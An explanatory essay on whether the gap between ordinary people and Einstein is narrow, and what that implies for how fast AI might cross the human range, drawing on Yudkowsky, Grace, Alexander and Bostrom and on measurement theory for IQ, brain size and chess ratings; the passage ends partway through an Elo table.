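# Common-sense arguments and measured evidence about intelligence gaps in forecasting AI progress

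## How far an ordinary mind is from Einstein's, and why forecasters ask

The narrow-range argument holds that once artificial intelligence (AI) matches a dull person, it should surpass a genius almost at once. The reasoning is that all human brains share nearly the same plan, so the gap between a dull person and a genius must be tiny compared with the gap between either of them and an animal. The argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom took it up in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It conflicts with a historical record, mostly of game-playing programs, in which machines needed decades to get from beginner to champion. Forecasters care whether the argument or the record is the better guide because the answer changes how much warning people would have before AI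 outdoes the best of them.

### Three drawings of a line

The usual source for the argument is Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), a short essay with three drawings of a horizontal line. The first shows only the "village idiot" at the left end and Einstein at the right. This is the scale of everyday life. Yudkowsky writes that people deal socially only with other people, so they never meet a mind outside it.

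His second line adds a mouse and a chimpanzee and extends much further to the right. All four names are now close together near the left, with Einstein next to the village idiot, and the rest of the line is empty. He puts the two men together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he describes the remaining differences as "engine tweaks". He adds that a chimp couldn't tell them apart. He calls the quantity he means "brain-design-distance", which is how much the designs of two minds differ. This may or may not match how differently the two minds perform.

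The third line shows how Yudkowsky thinks some other people picture intelligence. He credits the researcher Carl Shulman with noticing that some academics who talk about transhumanism (the use of technology to take people beyond present human limits) seem to have a different scale in mind. From least to most intelligent, it places a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot, an average human, a college professor, a "transhuman" and Einstein at even intervals. This makes the step from average human to professor as long as the step from mouse to chimp.

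Yudkowsky had heard a version of this view in person. In 2006 MIRI, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded a conference on the future of AI, which first met at Stanford that year, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page. One of the speakers was Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. A blog post by an audience member, *short attention span theater* (2006), describes him using his own cartoons to attack Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload human intelligence to computers. According to Yudkowsky, Hofstadter looked at the drawing with the idiot beside Einstein and said that it seemed wrong to him, and that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

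Yudkowsky says he was speechless, especially because Hofstadter was one of his childhood heroes. He put the disagreement down to a "cultural gap". He had read about Jupiter Brains, imaginary computers the size of a planet, when he was twelve, and those were the kind of thing he pictured at the right end of the line. He also concedes that arguing from science fiction is a fallacy. The essay gives no reasons for Hofstadter's view, so his exact objection is unclear. He may have doubted that the line runs so far past Einstein, or he may have thought the stretch between the idiot and Einstein was too short compared with what lies to the left of it. The first objection affects forecasts of what could come after AI has passed the best people, and the second affects forecasts of how long AI will take to cross the human range.

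All three drawings also rank every mind in a single order, from less to more intelligent. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) points out that forecasts of an "intelligence explosion" depend on the same assumption, because intelligence can't be plotted against time unless minds can be ranked this way.

### Terms for the gap

The *human range* on a task runs from the performance of the weakest ordinary person, or a beginner, to that of the best person in the world. *The range of human intelligence*, a page from Katja Grace's forecasting research group, AI Impacts, conservatively puts the range for chess at about 800 to 2800 Elo. Elo ratings are calculated from game results, and a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one. The 2,000-point gap between a beginner and the world champion is five 400-point steps, which gives expected odds of 100,000 to one.

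*Crossing time* is the calendar time between the first AI to reach the bottom of the human range on a task and the first to exceed the top. In draughts, a 1952 program could challenge a respectable amateur, and in 1994 the program Chinook beat the second-highest-rated player ever. AI Impacts counts that as around forty years. The example fits the definition only roughly, since a respectable amateur is already some way above a beginner.

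Two more terms describe where one person stands among others. A *standard deviation* (SD) is a unit of spread in a population. Test makers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and one SD is 15 points, so a score of 145 is 3 SD above the mean. In a normal distribution, about 1 person in 740 scores higher than that. A *percentile* is the share of a group that someone outperforms. According to an editor's note on Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, scored better than 89% of humans on the SAT, the LSAT and the bar exam. That would be the 89th percentile, though the people who take a bar exam are not a random sample of humans. Both measures compare people with other people, so they don't measure how far any person is from a mouse.

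*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In one of Alexander's invented scenarios, AI is still less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065 and far smarter than Einstein in 2066, a takeoff of about a year. Unlike a crossing time, which covers one task and ends when AI beats the best person at it, a takeoff covers general ability and continues past that point. The word is a little loaded. *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, raises the complaint that "takeoff" already suggests something fast, like an aeroplane or a rocket.

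### Decades or days

Yudkowsky's essay gives no dates for AI. AI Impacts describes a further step, from a short distance on the line to a short time. On this argument, if the human range is narrow, moving an AI across it should also take little work, and progress around human level will look very fast.

Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, illustrated what this would mean with two forecasts in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). In the first, AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimp in 2030, an average Joe in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. The second keeps the dates for the mouse and the chimp, but AI reaches the average Joe's level on January 1st, 2040 and Einstein's on January 2nd.

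Alexander offered the second version as something that could happen "for all we know", but if AI progresses at a steady speed, it requires Einstein to be very close to Joe. Suppose AI takes ten years to get from chimp to Joe and one day to get from Joe to Einstein. The second distance would then be only about 1/3,650 of the first. If it were any larger, progress would have to speed up.

He had worked through a milder case the year before in the *Superintelligence FAQ*. There he invents an "IQ" scale that includes animals, warning in capitals that IQ does not work this way, and assumes that computers gain two points on it every year. He then changes the scores, reasoning that evolution took far longer to get from rats to chimps than from chimps to people, but keeps the rate at two points a year.

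| Level | Score on the first scale | Date | Score on the second scale | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
| Chimp | 30 | 2035 | 60 | 2035 |
| Village idiot | 60 | 2050 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average human | 100 | 2070 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 100 | 2055 |

(At two points a year the first scale should put the chimp in 2030. The slip shifts the later dates by five years and leaves the gaps between them alone.)

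AI takes seventy years to get from the village idiot to Einstein on the first scale and five on the second. The scales differ only in the scores Alexander gives to the animals and the people. The dates are identical up to 2050, so a forecaster in that imaginary world who knew only the past milestones could not tell which future was coming. She would need an independent reason to believe in one spacing or the other, which the narrow-range argument is meant to supply.

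Even the second scale, though, implies a takeoff of years. To explain how one could happen in days or weeks, Alexander turned to other mechanisms. Someone might move a human-level AI onto a computer two hundred times as powerful, or the AI might improve itself by doing AI research, with each improvement bringing the next one sooner. A forecast of a very sudden takeoff may therefore depend little on the similarity of human brains, so readers have reason to check what it does depend on.

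### What the time in between is for

In Alexander's slow scenario, AI takes fifty years to get from the average person's level to Einstein's, and some people remain smarter than the machines throughout. People could work with AI as equals, test and retest its programming, and build institutions for living with it. Planning in the 2010s would make little sense, since people in 2070 would know more and have more to spend. Alexander connects this with a remark by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison is fair if progress is slow. In the fast scenario, people would have one year between average and Einstein, and about five more before AI was as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond the village idiot. Anyone who waited for human-level AI before preparing would be starting very late.

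*How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a discussion post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the point at which AI is capable enough to matter to the economy from the later point at which it is capable enough to threaten human survival. On this view, the width of the human range determines how long the world spends between the two. Several questions in AI safety depend on how long that period lasts. One is whether developers can rely on iteration, which means finding faults in today's systems, fixing them and applying the lessons to the next generation. Iteration takes several generations of AI that are good enough to show the relevant faults and still weak enough for people to correct. Another question is how large a jump in ability a safety technique must survive. If a method works on an AI of average human ability and the next system is beyond Einstein, nobody will have tried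 it on anything in between.

The same concern applies to governments and courts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, warns that rapid AI progress would force decisions much faster than human institutions can handle, with no room for long deliberation or slow trial and error. Among other things, it recommends starting early to design new institutions, for instance to address the rights of digital beings. This advice is more valuable if the interval is expected to be short.

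Forecasters still disagree widely about *development effort*, the research, computing power and data needed to move an AI from one level of performance to another. *Foom & Doom 1*, a recent essay defending a very sharp takeoff, considers a future kind of AI that would replace today's language models. It estimates that getting this AI from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. By the essay's reckoning, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that is already fast by most people's standards, allows millions of person-years for the same stretch, which is at least tens of thousands of times as much.

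### Alexander's puzzle

In the 2017 post, Alexander says that he found Yudkowsky's argument really convincing when he first heard it and thought the data supported it. His example was Go, where no program had beaten a professional in a fair game as late as September 2015, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Then he read the data Grace had collected. Chess programs had taken about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best, and Go programs had also improved fairly gradually before AlphaGo. He concluded that in field after field, computers had needed decades to get from mediocre to genius. The similarity of human brains still seemed to him a good reason to expect AI to cover that range quickly, so he asked how to reconcile the "common-sense force" of Yudkowsky's argument with the "empirical force" of Grace's data.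 He tried several explanations, but none fully satisfied him.

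## The argument from similar brains, premise by premise

### Three claims from one diagram

Yudkowsky's drawing of Einstein beside the village idiot can support three claims: there is vast room for minds above Einstein, human brains are close in design, and AI will cross the human range quickly. Only the third is a forecast. The first two could both be true even if AI spent fifty years between the village idiot's level and Einstein's.

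The texts argue at most length for the claim that minds can be much smarter than Einstein. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky says that human brains evolved for chasing deer and for arguing over shares of the meat, so it is remarkable that Einstein got physics out of one. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report on what a mind gains by investing in its own improvement, Yudkowsky (2013) sees "great visible headroom for improvement over the human level of intelligence". Brundage (2015), reviewing Bostrom's book in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reports that Bostrom thinks the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence, partly because software is easy to copy, edit and give more memory. A reader commenting on the economics site Econlib (2013) adds that many gene variants affect intelligence, and that a person with all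 the helpful ones would be well past the smartest people ever observed.

Some people doubt that there is much room above Einstein, but the amount of room doesn't settle how long AI would take to cross the range from the village idiot to Einstein. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thought AI research might one day face "a kind of wall" because of exponentially growing complexity, and that people might face the same wall. Even if that wall stood just above Einstein, AI could still reach it quickly. In the slow scenario of the *Superintelligence FAQ*, by contrast, AI ends up as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond the village idiot, but only in 2190, after a crossing that lasts decades.

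The 2008 essay describes the differences between human brains as "tiny, in the space of brain designs". The 2013 report goes further and says that even humans and chimpanzees share most of their neural architecture.

There is less support for the claim that AI would cross the range of human ability quickly. The 2013 report gives a range of seconds to years for a self-improving AI to reach superintelligence. Bostrom's remark about Einstein comes from his discussion of how fast human-level AI might become superintelligent, the subject of the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6*, but Brundage reports that Bostrom took fast and moderate takeoffs seriously without ruling out a slow one. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, spelled out the forecast in order to attack it. On that forecast, AI would cross the band of human ability "in a blink" and would be superhuman before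 anyone noticed that it was nearly human.

To get from similar brains to that forecast takes four steps.

1. Human brains are nearly identical, compared with the difference between a human brain and a chimp's.
2. A small design distance means a small distance in ability.
3. A small distance in ability takes little development effort.
4. Little development effort means little calendar time.

Each of the four steps sounds reasonable, but small doubts add up. A forecaster who gave every step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, should give all four being true about a 41% chance. AI might still cross the range quickly for some other reason.

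### How alike human brains are

The essay's list of shared brain parts is weak support for step 1, because a chimp has all of them too. The 2013 report has a better argument, based on how sexual reproduction reshuffles the parents' genes in each child. Suppose gene B helps only people who also carry gene A. While A is rare, most carriers of B lack it, so B doesn't help them and doesn't spread. A has to become common first, and a third gene that needs both can spread only after both are common. So complex brain machinery can build up only from genes that nearly everybody already has. The differences between people are mostly what Yudkowsky calls a "surface froth" of changes that work independently of one another. On this account, people differ in many small ways, but hardly ever in whether they have a whole mental faculty.

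Yudkowsky himself writes, though, that human brains also look like scaled-up chimp brains, with around four times the volume, a larger prefrontal cortex and little change in gross anatomy. He thinks most of the difference between the species is in the brain's algorithms, which anatomy doesn't show. That seems fair, since a few hundred thousand generations of change separate the two lineages, and whatever spread through one never reached the other. So step 1 holds as a comparison. But if two brains can look this similar when only one belongs to a species that has been to the Moon, similarity of design is a poor guide to ability, and step 2 is doubtful.

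### From design to ability

The case for step 2 is that things built to the same plan usually do much the same things. For example, nearly every child learns to speak, while chimps don't. AI Impacts also reports the suggestion that the human range looks wide only because humans are judging it. Yudkowsky illustrates the same idea with a chimp who can't tell Einstein from the village idiot, although this may reflect the chimp's limitations more than any closeness in intelligence between the two people.

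Runners are a difficult case for this step. Their bodies have nearly identical designs, yet AI Impacts puts the fastest people at about twice the speed of mediocre runners over 100 metres and four times their speed over a mile. Some of Yudkowsky's own examples are difficult for it too. He notes that the mathematician John von Neumann produced far more than twice the scientific output of an average person of his time, apparently without needing a brain even twice the average size. He also thinks some people probably cannot understand linear algebra at all. A defender can reply that these differences are still small compared with the gap between any human and a chimp, which may be true but depends on how one measures ability.

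Grace takes the objection to its extreme by comparing a dead person with a living one. A dead brain can closely resemble a live one, so by the diagram's standard the two are very close in design. Yet AI passed the ability of a dead human long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it was about to surpass living people.

A commenter on Grace's post objected that dead brains differ from live ones in the most important respect, the movement of electrical impulses. If structure is what counts, the commenter wrote, a dead brain might be very intelligent if somebody could switch it on. Grace agreed about the impulses. Her point was that similar surface structure isn't enough, and that intelligent and unintelligent brains must also differ in important ways that aren't visible in their structure.

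The commenter is right that the dead brain is an extreme case, but the objection makes the narrow-range argument harder to defend. If closeness means similar anatomy, step 1 is easy to defend but the dead brain refutes step 2. Defining closeness as similar activity makes step 2 plausible, but step 1 then needs evidence that the idiot's brain and Einstein's work in nearly the same way, which a list of shared organs doesn't provide.

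### What apes suggest about effort

A defender can give up step 2 and keep the forecast by arguing directly from brain design to development effort. If a few tweaks separate the idiot's brain from Einstein's, engineers should also need only a few tweaks, however much those tweaks change ability. AI Impacts describes the argument in this form. A large gap in ability would even make the forecast more dramatic, since AI would gain a lot of ability from little work.

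The best evidence that improvements to the brain are easy to find comes from human evolution. By Yudkowsky's figures, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each improvement had been ten times harder to find than the one before, progress should have slowed. He admits that picking three named fossils is arbitrary, but he thinks brain sizes, throat shapes, tools and campfires point to steady or slightly accelerating change. Brains had also been evolving for hundreds of millions of years before this stretch began. He therefore calls human intelligence "the icing on top of the cake that is chimpanzee intelligence", and he would find it strange if engineers could build chimpanzee-level intelligence but then fail to reach the human level.

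He tests this by imagining that engineers take eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. He says this would astonish him. Evolution is blind and slow, while engineers can plan ahead, so anything evolution did in a short time should not take them long.

One objection is that selection for better brains may have become a thousand times stronger once early humans competed mainly with their brains, so a lot of it could fit into a short time. Yudkowsky answers with two standard formulas. A mutation that gives its carriers a fitness advantage of *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population, and in a population of *N* it needs about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. With an advantage of 3% and half a million individuals, the chance is 6% and the spread takes 875 generations, or roughly 22,000 years at 25 years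 per generation. If helpful mutations had brought much smaller benefits as brains improved, nearly all of them would have died out. He allows that intense selection may explain part of the pace, but he thinks steeply falling returns are unlikely.

Luck might also explain the fossil record. Observers exist only where intelligence evolved, so their history would include its evolution even if that was extremely improbable. Yudkowsky responds using work by Shulman and Bostrom. If evolving intelligence required several very improbable steps, then on planets where all of them occurred, the steps would tend to be spread about evenly over the time available, whatever their relative difficulty. The few million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans are too short to plausibly include one of them.

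Culture is harder to deal with. Humans outnumber chimps and pass on what they learn, so some of the gap in achievement comes from numbers and language. Getting to the Moon, for example, took many people. If a species gets most of the benefit of sharing knowledge when it first becomes able to share any, further improvements to its brains may never bring as large a gain again. Yudkowsky replies that chimps who could copy skills directly into each other's heads would probably still never grasp linear algebra, even in a million years. He also suggests that humans may be only 1% of the way to perfect sharing. But he concedes that the move from 0% to 1% could be worth more than all the rest, and he works through several more objections and replies without clearly settling the question. The evolutionary time was short either way, but culture puts in doubt how much individual ability evolution produced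 in that time.

One of Grace's commenters used the same history to argue that superhuman AI would arrive quickly. The commenter guessed that among 10,000 chimps, at least one might match a person with an IQ of 70 on Raven's matrices, a test of abstract pattern recognition. Such a small gap would make sense if selection for intelligence had been weak for most of mammal history, perhaps because general intelligence is of little use below the human level. Grace doubted that explanation. She would expect some animals to have a lot of a trait that is useless below some threshold, such as flight, and the rest to have none. But animals seem to be spread across a range of intelligence.

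She accepted that weak selection would put the best chimp fairly near the best human, because improvements in design would account for that distance. But she pointed out that AI could still take a long time to get from the level of a chimp to that of Einstein if the human range is wide. The speed of evolution between species is weak evidence about the distance from the weakest human to the strongest, which may have a different cause.

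### A yard full of rocket cars

Grace explains that cause with an analogy. You have a yard full of rocket cars that look much the same, but some reach a few hundred miles per hour and others barely move. You are building another car, which can't yet keep up with the slowest one in the yard. Since the cars in the yard are so similar, you conclude that once yours reaches two miles per hour, it will soon be going very fast.

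The mistake is easy to see if some of the slow cars are rocket cars with broken fuel tanks. Such a car already contains nearly all the design work that a fast car needs, and a mechanic can fix it in an afternoon. Your car is just as slow, but because you don't yet know how to build a fast one. Getting from the first car that could do two miles per hour to a rocket car took about two centuries. In Grace's terms, the smartest humans may be better *instantiations* (better-made copies) of the same design, and need not have a better design.

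This means we can't infer effort from design, so step 3 fails. The distance between two humans reflects the effort needed to repair an underlying design that works, but an AI that scores as badly as an impaired person has no such design to repair.

Yudkowsky's report contains a similar thought in a footnote. If a visitor from the future told him that AI had taken as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to reach *Homo erectus*, he would infer that engineers had matched the performance "without building anything remotely like an actual *Homo erectus*". He already knew from chess programs that this was possible, since they beat people by methods quite unlike a person's, and the methods don't carry over to other human abilities. His argument about cake and icing therefore applies to an AI that shares most of its design with a brain, but much less to one that reaches the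 same score some other way.

The commenter who objected to the dead brain also argued that, even if Grace is right about people, computers might quickly become better versions of whatever design they have, and one such design might cover a wider range of ability than the human design does. Grace replied that the most advanced AI is by definition the best anyone has managed to build. Grace added that, with so much effort going into the field, it would be odd for researchers to have a good design but only broken, easily fixed copies of it.

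This reply is weaker than the rest of her case. A design can sometimes perform much better on more hardware, and Yudkowsky considers in his report a case where someone tries a promising AI on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. The design may look worse than it is until somebody pays for the hardware. But in that case the speed of the crossing depends on how the AI responds to computing power, and the similarity of human brains doesn't help predict that.

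The original argument would work well in one situation, where engineers copied the human brain closely. Like the slow cars in the yard, their machine would contain hidden design work. A first version that performed badly might need only repairs, and a good copy might never pass through the bottom of the human range.

### Why people would differ anyway

Grace's last objection is that harmful mutations help explain why so many people have lower ability, like the slow cars in the analogy. Every generation brings new mutations, and most of those that affect a complicated organ make it worse. Natural selection removes the harmful ones only gradually, so every population carries some. People differ in ability partly because some carry more of this damage than others.

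Population genetics has a standard approximation for the size of the effect. Let *V* be the genetic variance in a trait, which is the square of its standard deviation. Each generation, new mutations add an amount *V*ₘ, and selection removes a fraction *s* of the variance already there. The variance in the next generation is

*V* − *sV* + *V*ₘ.

It stops changing when the loss equals the gain, so that *sV* = *V*ₘ. The balance is therefore

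*V* ≈ *V*ₘ / *s*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation mutation adds one squared point of variance on some test and selection removes 1% of the total variance. The two balance when the variance is 100, which is a standard deviation of 10 points. At a variance of 50, selection would remove only half a squared point per generation, so the spread would grow. Selection four times as strong would cut the variance to 25 and the standard deviation to 5. The formula is rough, and it leaves out schooling, illness and other non-genetic causes.

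It also leaves out how hard the brain was to design. Imagine two species with the same mutation rate, the same harm from a typical mutation and the same strength of selection. Evolution took ten million years to produce one species' brain and five hundred million to produce the other's. Both species would end up with the same spread of ability, so an observer could not work out from that spread alone which brain was easier to improve.

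Grace allows that the spread carries some information if the harm a single mutation does is closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly smarter human. This would enter the formula through *V*ₘ, which grows with the square of a typical mutation's effect. She also makes the whole argument conditional on harmful mutations causing much of the variation, which is a question for biologists.

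The objection has force even if a forecaster is unsure of the answer. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that mutations alone would make people differ widely in intelligence, whether intelligence is easy or hard to improve. Suppose she also thinks that, if mutations alone would not do this, people would differ widely only if intelligence is easy to improve. Wide differences are then certain in the easy case and 60% likely in the hard one. If she began with even odds on "easy", observing wide differences should raise her probability to 62.5%. If the 60% were 90%, it would rise to only about 53%. The more confident she is that mutations alone would produce wide differences, the less observing them should change her estimate.

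The same limit applies to people who argue the other way, from a wide human range to slow AI progress. If many low scorers have damaged versions of a good design, the width of the range shows how much damage the design can suffer, not how many years engineers need to get AI from the bottom of the range to the top. AI Impacts thinks the human range is wide, but accepts that without more knowledge of the causes, "we cannot conclude much at all about the likely pace of progress in AI". It gives two examples of evidence that would help. If human intelligence were rising quickly because of new improvements to the brain's architecture, such improvements would probably not be hard to find. If spending more energy on thinking made people much smarter, scaling up an AI might do a lot for it too.

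The harmful mutations weaken the case for a quick crossing, but they support the claim that intelligence above Einstein's is possible, even without any change to the human design. If everyone carries some harmful mutations, then Einstein did too, and a person with none would probably have outdone him. The Econlib comment makes a similar point about helpful gene variants.

### From effort to calendar time

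Step 4 infers that less work will take less time, but this can fail if effort per year changes. Brundage reports Bostrom's formula for the speed of improvement, which divides "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving a system, by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. Progress that needs 1,000 researcher-years takes ten years with 100 researchers and one year with 1,000, if the work divides that neatly. Often it doesn't, as in the programmers' saying, quoted by Yudkowsky, that nine women can't have a baby in one month.

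The strongest argument for a short crossing is that AI would help do the research. Bostrom uses "crossover point" for the moment when a system starts contributing more to its own improvement than its developers do. After that, optimization power, the numerator of his fraction, could grow rapidly. Yudkowsky argues that physics would allow minds to think at least a million times as fast as ours. At a million times our speed, a year of thinking would take about 31 seconds. If such minds did the research, even a large amount of it could take little time.

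Brundage notes that Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong relationship between funding for a technology, a proxy for effort, and how fast it then improved. The economist Robin Hanson objects that intelligence consists of many separate mental modules, so there is no single place to improve it. He also can't see how one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

A single discovery might instead cause a sudden jump in AI progress. Grace's commenter thought that AI was missing a major piece of general intelligence and might need only one big insight and a lot of work. Grace replied that the effects of big insights usually spread out over time. She was looking for technologies that had suddenly jumped by the equivalent of at least fifteen years of earlier progress, and in 2015 she knew of only about five.

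An AI that thinks fast also has to wait for slow things, such as building chips or running experiments. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from Forethought, studies the loop in which better AI helps produce the next improvement in AI. It treats the time each trip around this loop takes as pivotal and neglected. Crossing the human range in ten trips would take ten months if each trip took a month, and ten years if each took a year. More computing power can change both the number of trips and their length. We can't estimate either from the similarity of human brains.

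## What a distance between two minds can mean

The narrow-range argument depends on comparing the gaps between minds, which takes more information than ranking them. If Ann finished a race ahead of Bob, and Bob finished ahead of Carl, you need their times to tell whether Ann beat Bob by more than Bob beat Carl.

### Order, intervals and ratios

In the early 1940s the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens developed a classification of measurement scales that is still in use. He started from the fact that we can record the same thing in different numbers, such as a length in inches or centimetres. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), he defined each type of scale by the changes that turn one legitimate set of numbers into another.

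An *ordinal* scale records only order. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is ordinal because it ranks each mineral above the ones it can scratch. Any renumbering that keeps the order is as good as the original. If three minds A, B and C score 1, 2 and 4, the gap from B to C is twice the gap from A to B. If they are renumbered 1, 3 and 4, the order is the same, but the gap from A to B is now twice the gap from B to C. Both sets of numbers record the same facts, so there is no answer to which gap is bigger. Alexander's two invented "IQ" scales differ in the same way. Both put the rat, the chimp and the people in the same order, but AI took seventy years to get from the village idiot to Einstein on one scale and five years on the other.

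An *interval* scale, such as degrees Celsius, allows fewer changes. You can multiply every number by a positive constant *a* and add a constant *b*, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The *b* disappears when you subtract one reading from another, and the *a* cancels when you divide one gap by another, so the ratio of two gaps stays the same. For example, 10°, 20° and 30° Celsius are evenly spaced, and so are the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 50°, 68° and 86°. But 20° Celsius isn't "twice as hot" as 10°, because the zero is arbitrary. A *ratio* scale, such as length or weight, has a real zero, so one thing can be twice as long as another.

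A property can move up this list when somebody finds a better way to measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mention later hardness tests, such as those of Brinell and Vickers, which allow ratio scales. Corundum and diamond are adjacent on the Mohs scale, at 9 and 10, but far apart on these scales. So a better scale for minds may exist, even though we mostly know only their order. Anyone who compares gaps between minds still needs to say which scale they mean.

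Some statisticians think Stevens's scheme does more harm than good. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who use his terms ignore both the original criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. They wrote when designers of statistical software had begun to use the types as a guide. An analyst may well get something useful from averaging ordinal numbers, but a claim about gaps is still unsupported if renumbering the same facts reverses it.

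### What an IQ point is

Test makers typically derive IQ scores from ranks, although IQ looks like an interval scale because 15 points is one standard deviation anywhere on it. They give the test to a large sample, put the raw scores in order, and convert each person's rank into the matching point on a normal curve. Someone who does better than 50% of the sample gets 100, someone who does better than 84.1% gets 115, and someone who does better than 97.7% gets 130.

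If these three people got 30, 41 and 42 questions right on a 60-question test, the raw gaps would be 11 questions and 1 question, but the IQ gaps would be 15 points each. Their IQs would be the same if they got 30, 31 and 55 right and their ranks did not change. The bell shape comes from the conversion, so it is not evidence of how intelligence itself is distributed.

Population size also limits how high a rank-based score can go. The best of eight billion people is about 6.3 SD above the mean, which makes an IQ of about 195. This person would get 195 whether they were barely ahead of the runner-up or far beyond anyone who had ever lived. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander reports a calculation by Stephen Hsu that a certain kind of genetic engineering could eventually produce people a hundred SD above average. Alexander translates this as an IQ of 1,000 or so,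 though at 15 points per SD it would be 1,600. No population is large enough for either score to be a rank, so the score has to refer to some underlying quantity that keeps growing as helpful gene variants add up.

Psychologists have tried to find such a quantity. In the 1920s L. L. Thurstone proposed absolute scaling, which puts groups of different ages on one scale using the questions they share. Suppose half of ten-year-olds and 84% of twelve-year-olds can answer one question, while 16% of ten-year-olds and half of twelve-year-olds can answer a harder one. If ability follows a normal curve in both groups, the two questions are one SD apart in each. So the groups have the same spread, and the average twelve-year-old is one SD ahead of the average ten-year-old. IQ scores don't show this gap, because the average child of every age scores 100.

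A researcher can check whether the pattern holds by asking more questions. Even if it does, the units come from the assumption of normal curves. The method also needs questions that some members of each group get right and others get wrong, and it isn't obvious what those would be for mice and physicists.

*Item response theory* drops the normal curve. It models the chance that a given person answers a given question correctly. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, a person of ability θ facing a question of difficulty *b* succeeds with probability

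1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *b*))).

The model places people and questions on one scale, where a gap represents a change in the odds of success. A person one unit more able than another has about 2.7 times the odds of answering any given question correctly. This depends on assuming that only one ability matters and that the odds are determined by ability minus difficulty.

Benjamin Wright, in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, claims that Rasch measurement produces an interval scale and that it is almost impossible to think quantitatively without one. The second claim is a reason to want an interval scale, but it isn't evidence that intelligence has one. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science*, argues that psychologists take for granted that mental attributes are quantities. He thinks they barely notice that this is a hypothesis, partly because psychology gains money and standing from looking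 quantitative. In his view, users of item response models have never seriously tested the hypothesis either.

A textbook chapter, *Measurement Theory*, describes the two camps. Michell's side prefers *additive conjoint measurement*, which checks whether the order of people's results matches the pattern that adding two quantities would produce. Others, including Borsboom and Mellenbergh, reply that item response theory already provides useful tools. Sijtsma, one of the critics, concedes that taking the objection seriously could greatly slow psychological research.

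Even a perfect fit wouldn't show which gaps are bigger. If we replace θ with *x* = e^θ and *b* with *y* = e^*b*, the formula becomes *x*/(*x* + *y*) and makes the same predictions. Three people at θ = 0, 1 and 2 are evenly spaced, but on the new scale they are at 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the second gap is nearly three times the first. Rasch units are a sensible choice if equal gaps should multiply the odds by the same factor. A forecaster may want equal gaps to mean something else, such as equal amounts of research.

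### Mouse, chimp and human

Alexander ran into the same problem when he looked for a measure that would include animals. He settled on the *encephalization quotient* (EQ), which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. He gives EQs of 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans.

| Step | By ratio | By difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse to chimp | 2.5 / 0.5 = 5 | 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
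| Chimp to human | 7.5 / 2.5 = 3 | 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 |

The step from mouse to chimp is larger than the step from chimp to human when measured as a ratio, but the step from chimp to human is two and a half times as large when measured as a difference. Alexander says he doesn't know which measure to use. A commenter suggested logarithms, but another pointed out that subtracting logarithms is equivalent to comparing ratios.

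Both calculations are correct, and because EQ has a real zero, both are meaningful as comparisons of brain size. The problem is using EQ to stand for intelligence. If intelligence rises in proportion to EQ, we should compare differences in EQ. If each doubling of EQ adds the same amount of intelligence, we should compare ratios. If we know only that more EQ goes with more intelligence, we again have only an ordinal scale.

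Both sides of the argument can easily cite the same EQ table, and EQ may be a poor measure of intelligence. Commenters on Alexander's post gave dolphins an EQ of about 4, well above chimps, and baleen whales 1.7 or 1.8, below elephants. In a common version of the formula, expected brain size grows with body weight to the power of two thirds, so a person who doubled in weight without losing any intelligence would fall from 7.5 to about 4.7. Alexander's own doubt is that most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient without making it smaller, which no measure of size would detect. He calls brain size "some kind of very weak Fermi calculation proxy measure", where a Fermi calculation is a rough estimate from whatever numbers are at hand.

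### Carlsen, the median player and the engine

Chess has a better scale, and people still disagree about what its gaps mean. If *d* is a player's Elo rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. This is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of the question and different units.

| Rating lead (*d*) | Expected score per game | Expected odds |
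|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 1.8 to 1 |
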